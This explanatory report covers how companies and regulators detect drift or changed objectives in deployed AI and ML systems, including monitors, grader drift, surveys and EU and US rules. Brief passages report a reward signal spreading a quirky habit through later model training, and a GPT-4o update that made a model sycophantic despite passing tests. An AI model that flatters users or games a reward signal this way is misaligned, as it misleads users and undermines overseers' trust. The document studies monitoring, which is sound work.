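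OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first complaints. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that mentions of creatures rose again in this model, even though it never had that personality. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if developers reuse the model's replies as training data.

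The most direct evidence came from examining the reward signal instead of inferring it from behaviour. The signal scored replies with creature words higher than similar replies without them. Developers could run the same comparison before training, but only for features they think to check.

A monitor on the word "goblin" would have detected the change quickly, but nobody had a reason to choose that word in advance. Monitoring every word would take only 2.2 times as long to detect a change. With 50,000 words and the same overall false alarm rate of one per 10,000 cases, the delay formula gives ln(500,000,000)/D instead of ln(10,000)/D. The harder problem is that users' topics change every day, so the news would cause many of the alarms. Developers could avoid this by giving each new model the same prompts as the last one.

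### A break in engagement on X

Outsiders cannot inspect a company's reward signals. On 13 July 2024 Elon Musk, who owns the social network X, endorsed Donald Trump for president. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) examined whether X had then begun to favour Musk's posts, using data from 1 January to 25 October. Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, describes their method. They applied a CUSUM to each measure of engagement to find when it jumped above its past average, and the date was about 13 July. They then compared Musk's account with other prominent political accounts:

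| Measure | Increase, Musk | Increase, other accounts | Musk's growth relative to the others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 2.38 / 1.57 = 1.52 |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% | 3.38 / 2.52 = 1.34 |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 2.86 / 2.30 = 1.24 |

For views, they used a difference-in-differences calculation, which subtracts the other accounts' change from Musk's:

(Musk after − Musk before) − (others after − others before) ≈ 6.4 million views.

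This removes any change that adds the same number of views to every account, but not one that multiplies every account's views by the same factor, because Musk already had about 4.43 million more views on average. If every account's views had grown by 57%, his lead would have grown by 0.57 × 4.43, or about 2.5 million, without any special treatment. That leaves roughly 3.9 million views to explain.

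A change in X's ranking could explain them, but so could the news. A gunman had tried to kill Trump that day, and Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the paper never mentions it. People may have come to X for political news, which is input drift. They may also have become more interested in Musk because he had joined the campaign. A feed that promotes whatever people are likely to engage with would then have shown his posts more widely, even if its objective had not changed.

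The table's percentages imply that retweets per view rose by about 42% for Musk (3.38/2.38) and 61% for the others (2.52/1.57). If X had only shown the same posts to more people, the extra viewers would probably have been less interested, and retweets per view would have fallen. Users' behaviour must therefore have changed too, unless X changed how it counts views. The rise for Musk could be smaller because X boosted his posts or because the news drew casual readers to them.

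Graham and Andrejevic also compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones and found a break on 14 July. The Republican-leaning accounts gained about 952,000 additional views, but there was no significant partisan difference in retweets. Pixel Envy notes that the groups differed in more than party, since the Democrats were all politicians, while the Republicans were commentators and Trump's eldest son.

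Graham and Andrejevic say that nobody can be sure of the cause without inside access. X had published its ranking code, but Pixel Envy found no public update since July 2023. An earlier case did have inside evidence. In February 2023, the news site Platformer reported that about 80 engineers had altered the ranking after a tweet by President Biden outperformed one by Musk. Engagement data then appeared to support the report (Nickels, 2023, *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*).

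The 2024 analysis appeared more than three months after the break. A continuously updated chart could have shown the break within days, but the cause would have been just as unclear. Other study designs give better evidence about the ranking. For example, *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) used 120 test accounts to record what X displayed, which separates what the feed shows from how users react. Its data were collected in October and November, too late to compare the feed before and after 13 July.

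A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence still. Graham describes one that assigned 4,965 users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. The algorithm raised the share of right-leaning posts by 2.9 percentage points. Randomisation rules out differences between the users as the explanation, but one experiment measures the algorithm at only one time. To detect a changed objective, researchers would have to repeat the experiment, see whether the gap between the feeds had changed, and allow for changes in what people post.

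### Redefined diseases

Medicine should provide clearer cases, because medical bodies date each new definition they publish. But someone has to measure a model's performance before and after that date, and few developers plan to. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

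The new definition of obesity raised the share of American adults with the condition from 42.9% to 61.0%. A tool that identified everyone who meets the BMI definition would therefore find at most 70% (42.9/61.0) of those who have obesity under the new one. This figure is calculated from survey data, not measured on a deployed tool.

A hospital's records might show such a drop only gradually, because some doctors would adopt the new definition at once and others months later. Staff could measure the full effect immediately by applying the new definition to old records, but only if those records include waist measurements or body fat.

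### Graders who change their minds

A grader's criteria can change without any announcement. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners who had built products with language models. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to write automatic checks for a model that extracted the names of well-known people and things from 100 tweets, and they thought aloud as they graded the model's answers.

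The researchers saw two kinds of criteria drift. Participants added criteria after they saw new types of bad answers, and reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

The recorded grades did not always show the change. One participant twice failed an answer they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The researchers could notice this because participants were talking. A statistical test would have had little data, since some participants stopped after about ten grades. If someone regrades ten answers, at least six verdicts must change, all in the same direction, for a two-sided paired test to reach the 5% level.

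A study of nine people in one short session cannot show how common criteria drift is, and this one did not follow anyone into deployment. In a later study, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one written by a person. The human-written idea was the same both times, but the participants didn't know that an idea would be repeated.

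The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a 0–10 scale (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). This is weak evidence of a general drift, despite the paper's title. Individual ratings were so inconsistent that one person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the researchers could confidently call it a real change. With this much noise, it would take about 200 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.44 from one repeated idea.

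The researchers also used the first round of ratings to tune the AI system that selected ideas for the second. The tuned system seemed to choose better ideas, but the improvement disappeared after they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. People may have rated more leniently in the second round. The correction could also have hidden a real improvement, because subtracting one noisy rating from another makes an improvement harder to detect. Having each person rate several ideas twice would help to separate the two explanations.

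Netflix tested short explanations of why it recommends a film or series, such as its similarity to something the viewer has watched. A language model grades each explanation before anyone sees it. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how at least three people also graded each of about 300 explanations a week. An alert goes off if the model's rate of agreement with the majority verdict is more than two standard deviations below the average rater's, with the standard deviation calculated from the raters' own scores.

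No alert went off during Netflix's five-week trial with tens of millions of members, but people who read the explanations repeatedly found problems that required new grading rules. Some explanations met every essential criterion but were still confusing to read. Others compared stand-up specials that shared a genre label but came from very different cultural contexts. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines and retune the grader.

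The alert could not have found these gaps, because the raters and the model followed the same guidelines. It can also miss a fairly large decline in the grader. If three raters score 95%, 90% and 85%, their average is 90% and their standard deviation is 5 points, so the model's score could fall from 95% to 81% without an alert. The weekly reading was more useful for noticing that the criteria needed to change, although Kong and colleagues do not report how long each problem had gone unnoticed.

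### Graders that are models

An AI grader's severity can change when its provider replaces the model, even though models don't get tired or change their minds as human graders do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. Severity differed within all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A school that switched models between two year groups could see scores fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. Recalibrating each model on essays that people had scored reduced this false decline to 0.1 points.

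Sunkavalli also tested how many old essays a school would have to regrade to notice the switch. Twenty were enough to detect four of the five changes, each with at least 86% probability, and the smallest change needed about 100. The archive method therefore costs little when the grader is a model, and it is much faster than waiting for the scores of new essays to decline, which might happen for other reasons.

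When scores fall, an evaluator needs to know whether the system became worse or the grader became stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) combines the archive with betting to test for both. After every few new answers, the grader also scores an old answer that already has human scores. One set of bets, tracked by a test martingale, tests whether the gap between the grader's scores and the human ones has changed. Only a change in the grader can affect this gap on average. A second set of bets tests for a decline in the new answers.

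The diagnosis is a changed grader if the bet on the old answers wins first or soon after the bet on the new answers, and a worse system if only the bet on the new answers wins. Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 real answers in which the grader changed after the first 300. At every fifth step, the grader scored one answer from a set of 200 old ones.

| Change to the grader | Assistant's answers: correct diagnoses, median delay | Summaries: correct diagnoses, median delay |
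|---|---|---|
| A different, more lenient model | 60 of 60, 498 items | 50 of 60, 555 items |
| Stricter instructions | 57 of 60, 370 items | 60 of 60, 205 items |

The method wrongly reported that the grader had changed in 2 of 60 runs with no change. A common alternative, in which staff recheck an ordinary test on a rolling window after every case, raised false alarms in 75% of such runs for the assistant's answers and 67% for the summaries. A Page–Hinkley test with a well-chosen threshold had few false alarms, but it detected the more lenient grader in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively.

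Li's method needs enough old answers to identify what changed. With only 50, and one scored at every twentieth step, it wrongly attributed the change to the assistant in 48 of 60 runs in which only the grader had changed. The test on new answers detected a change long before the test on old answers had collected enough evidence. An operator who keeps too few old answers to save money could therefore try to fix an assistant that hasn't changed.

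Regrading this archive, like regrading any other, cannot reveal a new rule that nobody has given the grader. If the company gives the grader the new rule, the method may report that the grader has changed, which is correct, but the company intended that change. Li recognises that the human scores need refreshing when the standard changes.

New instructions may not be enough to make a grader apply a new criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criterion for each of 1,000 conversations about health and left the answers unchanged. A grader that followed its instructions should have reversed every verdict, but the verdict was reversed in 16.8% of cases in the test with Gemma and 32.2% in the test with Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked their quality by hand.

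Such a grader would make a changed objective much harder to detect. Suppose the company's refund rule should raise the assistant's failure rate from 10% to 15%, but the grader applies the rule in only 32% of the cases it affects. The recorded rate would then rise to about 11.6%. A CUSUM with an average run length of 10,000 would need more than 1,000 verdicts to detect this rise, compared with 310 for the full rise. Before relying on a grader's verdicts, the company could check that the grader fails a few answers written to break the new rule.

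### The cases that become public

A change in a deployed system gets reported only if somebody notices it. Mentions of goblins are easy to notice because the word is odd in a conversation about software. A reward that made a model slightly too agreeable about users' business plans might produce nothing that stands out in this way, and users who enjoyed the replies would have little reason to complain.

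This selection makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose developers make 20 harmful changes to their systems' rewards. Users notice 5 within three days, and nobody notices the other 15 for at least a year. Reports published in the first few months will show delays of at most three days and no misses, because they omit the 15 changes that nobody has noticed yet.

Companies also decide what to publish about their own mistakes. OpenAI gave a detailed timeline for the GPT-4o update but didn't report how often the model was sycophantic before and after it, so outsiders cannot calculate how quickly a given monitor would have raised an alarm. Outside audits have a different bias, because researchers tend to look for a break when they already suspect one, and a break that coincides with a famous event is more likely to attract attention.

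The GPT-4o update shows that a model can get good test results and satisfy trial users but still fall short of its developer's own standard. This one case cannot show how often such checks fail, because nobody knows how many similar faults they caught or missed in other updates.

A company could estimate how often it detects changes by planting some itself. For example, it could secretly alter one rule in the instructions for a random tenth of its grading, keep the resulting verdicts out of training and away from customers, and record whether staff notice and how long they take. Li tested a statistical monitor this way. A company would also have to test the people who read the alarms, since they decide whether anyone acts on them.

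## What monitoring teams do and what regulators require

For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work on machine learning systems. 77% said they monitor systems in use: 47% mainly with automated methods, 19% by hand, 9% through user feedback and 2% with a mixture. They cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most deployed models had no monitoring. Both results could be right, since someone who monitors only one model out of five counts as a "yes" in the newer survey.

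Most of the 91 respondents came through social media and 28 through a paid panel. 35% lived in Pakistan, and about half had three years of experience or less, so the respondents are not a cross-section of the industry.

### What teams watch

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues reviewed 94 sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026). Of these, 37 were academic, and most of the rest were vendors' websites and preprints. The sources most often covered operational performance (such as speed, errors and cost), input drift, safety and output drift. Only two covered concept drift, but that count somewhat overstates the neglect because the review counts predictive performance separately. Accuracy monitors often react to concept drift, although they need outcome labels.

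Fifteen of the 94 sources reported trouble getting labels. Some labels arrive late. Others never arrive, sometimes because someone acted on the prediction. For example, a bank that turns down a loan applicant doesn't learn whether that person would have repaid. In the 2025 survey, by contrast, poor or missing data made up 8% of the difficulties that respondents described. Only about 31 people answered that question, and many may have been monitoring quantities that need no labels, such as response time. Neither study reports what share of cases ever receives a label, so we can't use them to estimate typical detection delays.

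Many tools for language models make up for a shortage of labels by having a second model grade the replies, but that model can keep applying an old rubric after the objective has changed.

There is little evidence that monitoring tools work. Of 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tested it in live use. One vendor reports that more than 4,000 teams use its product, but that isn't evidence that the product detects changes.

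### Who handles the alarms

Software usually detects the problem and sends the alert. People choose what to measure beforehand and look for the cause afterwards. The review by Naveed and colleagues suggests that they find looking for the cause harder. The most common complaint, in 31 sources, was that faults were hard to trace to one part of a system. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came next, with 30.

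*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that NIST, the US standards institute, held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly.

In the 2025 survey, 60% of respondents said they usually find and fix a problem within two days, 27% said three days to a week, and 12% said longer. These times are a poor guide to how quickly anyone would notice a changed objective. They include repair time and cover obvious faults such as slow responses and crashed servers. Like the published incidents, they also leave out problems that nobody found.

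None of these studies measured how many alarms are false. Fifteen sources in the review described poor alerts or badly set thresholds, and survey respondents complained of alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention because so many alarms reveal no real problem. This is plausible, since a team that runs 100 checks a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, should expect an average of one false alarm a day.

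### Knowledge from outside the data

Staff can often explain an alarm only with information that the monitor does not have. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, reviewed 94 peer-reviewed studies that use such information. They give the example of an online shop with a model that predicts which customers will leave. An alert goes off because younger users are visiting fewer pages. There are at least three possible explanations:

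| Explanation | Where staff could find out | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A marketing campaign has temporarily brought in older shoppers | The campaign calendar | Wait |
| A competitor's sale has drawn younger users away | News of the market | Retrain the model |
| A change in the data format has corrupted the page counts | Error logs | Repair the data |

The same approach works for a changed objective. Suppose the shop used to count customers as lost after 90 days without a purchase and now counts them as lost after 30. Page visits stay the same, so the original alert does not go off, but the recorded share of lost customers jumps. An engineer who knows when the definition changed can quickly explain the jump, but might otherwise spend days looking for another cause, such as a new competitor.

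Leest and colleagues divide monitoring into verification, which checks whether conditions still match the assumptions behind the model, and validation, which checks whether the model still achieves what its owners want. Detecting a changed objective requires validation, since every assumption about the data may still hold. Some of the studies they reviewed used knowledge relevant to validation. In 21 studies, the monitor drew on expected events, such as a product launch, and in 13 it drew on norms, such as a rule that no more than 10% of users should receive a discount offer.

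A norm of this kind gives the monitor a limit to check, but someone has to notice when the limit changes. Engineers often record their monitoring rules only in chat messages or personal notes, which makes such changes harder to notice. The review catalogues the kinds of knowledge that researchers have used, but it does not measure how much that knowledge improves the speed or accuracy of diagnosis.

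### A proposal for digital health

Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks of AI models with formal tests that have known error rates. Their procedure starts by testing whether the data have changed. If they have, a second test asks whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ:

M₀ − M₁ > τ,

where M₀ is performance before deployment, such as accuracy, and M₁ is performance now. A hospital can also test whether M₁ has fallen below a fixed minimum. If performance has declined, staff look for the groups of patients most affected, collect labels for them and recalibrate the model.

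The main practical objection is the time it takes to label cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, a standard one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 540 labelled patients from each period. If a specialist takes ten minutes per case, labelling the new patients alone takes 90 hours. Showing that the same fall exceeds a tolerance of two points requires about 1,500 patients from each period, and labelling the new ones takes 250 hours. Testing five groups of patients separately would multiply the work by about five.

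Dolin and colleagues accept that labels are scarce and suggest labeling the most informative cases, or using substitutes such as billing codes and laboratory results. These substitutes are risky when the objective changes, because a billing code may keep its old meaning after doctors adopt a new definition of a disease.

Dolin and colleagues' test for concept drift also assumes that the mix of patients has stayed the same. If the mix has changed too, the hospital needs further methods to tell which change it has detected. Hospitals could instead use models that keep learning from new data, but Dolin and colleagues object that regulators need fixed versions to examine and that such models need frequent labels.

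The proposal covers models that predict outcomes, not language models, and it explicitly leaves out changes in what the labels mean.

### The European Union

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers must use the data to check whether each system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and risk management. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so the article covers a bank's loan model but probably not a customer-service assistant.

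Most requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI embedded in products.

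Article 72 may already apply to some companies. Digital Policy Alert lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of high-risk AI in certain regulated products. FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, notes that despite the postponement, the Act's general starting date still applies to provisions without dates of their own. These providers could therefore have to monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet bind them. The European Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring.

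Many duties under the EU AI Act depend on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its documents. If a provider changes the purpose of a high-risk system after its assessment, the Act treats the change as a substantial modification and requires a new assessment. A company can also become a provider by changing the purpose of someone else's system. For example, an employer that turned a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants would take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

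These rules cover changes that somebody has decided to make, and do not require a provider to find out whether its users now want something else. An intended purpose is also much broader than a criterion of success. If the bank starts to count only loans repaid on time as successes, the model's purpose is still to assess credit, even though many past loans would now be judged differently. The new criterion could still amount to a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance, but somebody at the bank first has to recognise that possibility.

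### The United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical AI as medical devices. Dolin and colleagues report that the agency's guidelines on medical software emphasise monitoring real-world performance with statistically valid methods. Under guidance the FDA issued in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

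A company could use such a plan to retrain a sepsis model on new patients every year. If a medical body then redefined sepsis, the plan would help only if the company had foreseen that kind of change. The guidance focuses on keeping a device safe and effective within a fixed use, and largely leaves the manufacturer to notice when doctors adopt a new definition. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that relies on an authorised plan has to follow that plan.

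NIST's 2026 report by Rao and colleagues sets no requirements. It divides monitoring into six categories, the first of which covers whether a system continues to work as intended. A company could do this kind of monitoring by checking the system against its original specification, even if nobody wants that specification any more. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, comes closer to addressing a changed objective. It recommends that organisations re-evaluate the business context of existing systems, schedule periodic reviews and define who is responsible for them.

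| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Must someone check that performance holds up? | Must someone check that the objective still holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | In law; most related requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, along with continued compliance | No, though a provider that changes the intended purpose may need a new assessment |
| FDA guidance | Not binding in itself | Recommended | Not explicitly; a new intended use falls outside a change plan |
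| NIST's 2026 report | Describes problems, sets no rules | No | No |
| NIST's 2023 framework | Voluntary | Recommended | Recommended, as a review of the business context |

### Change logs, reviews and owners

The simplest way to detect a changed objective is for whoever changes it to tell the people who run the system. A change log makes this routine. When the company adopts its refund rule on 1 March, the log entry could give the date, the old and new wording, the systems and graders it affects, and a few replies that used to pass and should now fail. Staff can run those replies through the automatic grader the same day, without waiting for hundreds of new verdicts.

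A log also helps to explain alarms, but an entry dated shortly before an alarm is only weak evidence of the cause. Detecting a rise in failures from 10% to 15% takes about 310 verdicts, as estimated earlier. If graders judge 50 answers a day, the alarm would come about six days after the change, so staff would have to look back at least a week. If the log has 24 entries a year at random dates, a false alarm has a 37% chance of following some entry within a week and a 60% chance within two weeks. Staff should therefore confirm the explanation by grading old answers again. Similarly, several announced reforms to British monetary policy had no matching change in the central bank's behaviour.

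A log misses changes that nobody announces. To find them, a company can schedule meetings where users, graders and policy staff review recent answers and identify any they would now reject. If the meetings were quarterly, a change would go undiscovered for about 45 days on average, longer than with a good chart. But meetings can reveal changes that a chart of verdicts would never detect. Policy staff could point out that the assistant is now allowed to grant refunds of up to $50, even though it never tries to, or that the graders are still using last year's rubric.

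Both methods need someone with the authority to say what the current criterion is. Engineers can measure how often an assistant mentions the refund policy, but they can't decide whether it should. A named owner of the objective could approve each new rule, make sure the graders receive it, and tell investigators whether an alarm reflects a decision or a fault. In the 2025 survey, better traceability between business objectives, requirements and metrics made up 12% of the improvements respondents chose, behind easier set-up of monitors at 19%.

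There is little evidence on how well any of this works. The best comes from the Netflix trial, where weekly reading by people revealed a need for new grading rules that the statistical alert missed. This supports regular reading, but the trial had no comparison team that went without it. The review by Naveed and colleagues found ten sources that addressed organisational and skill gaps, mostly through simpler dashboards, documentation and process guides. How to divide responsibility between teams remained an open problem.

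A company could test fairly cheaply whether a change log helps investigators find the cause of an alarm. It could collect past alarms whose causes are now known, give one group of investigators the data and the log and another group only the data, and compare how often and how quickly each group finds the cause. The set should include some false alarms, because investigators with a log may be too ready to blame the most recent change.
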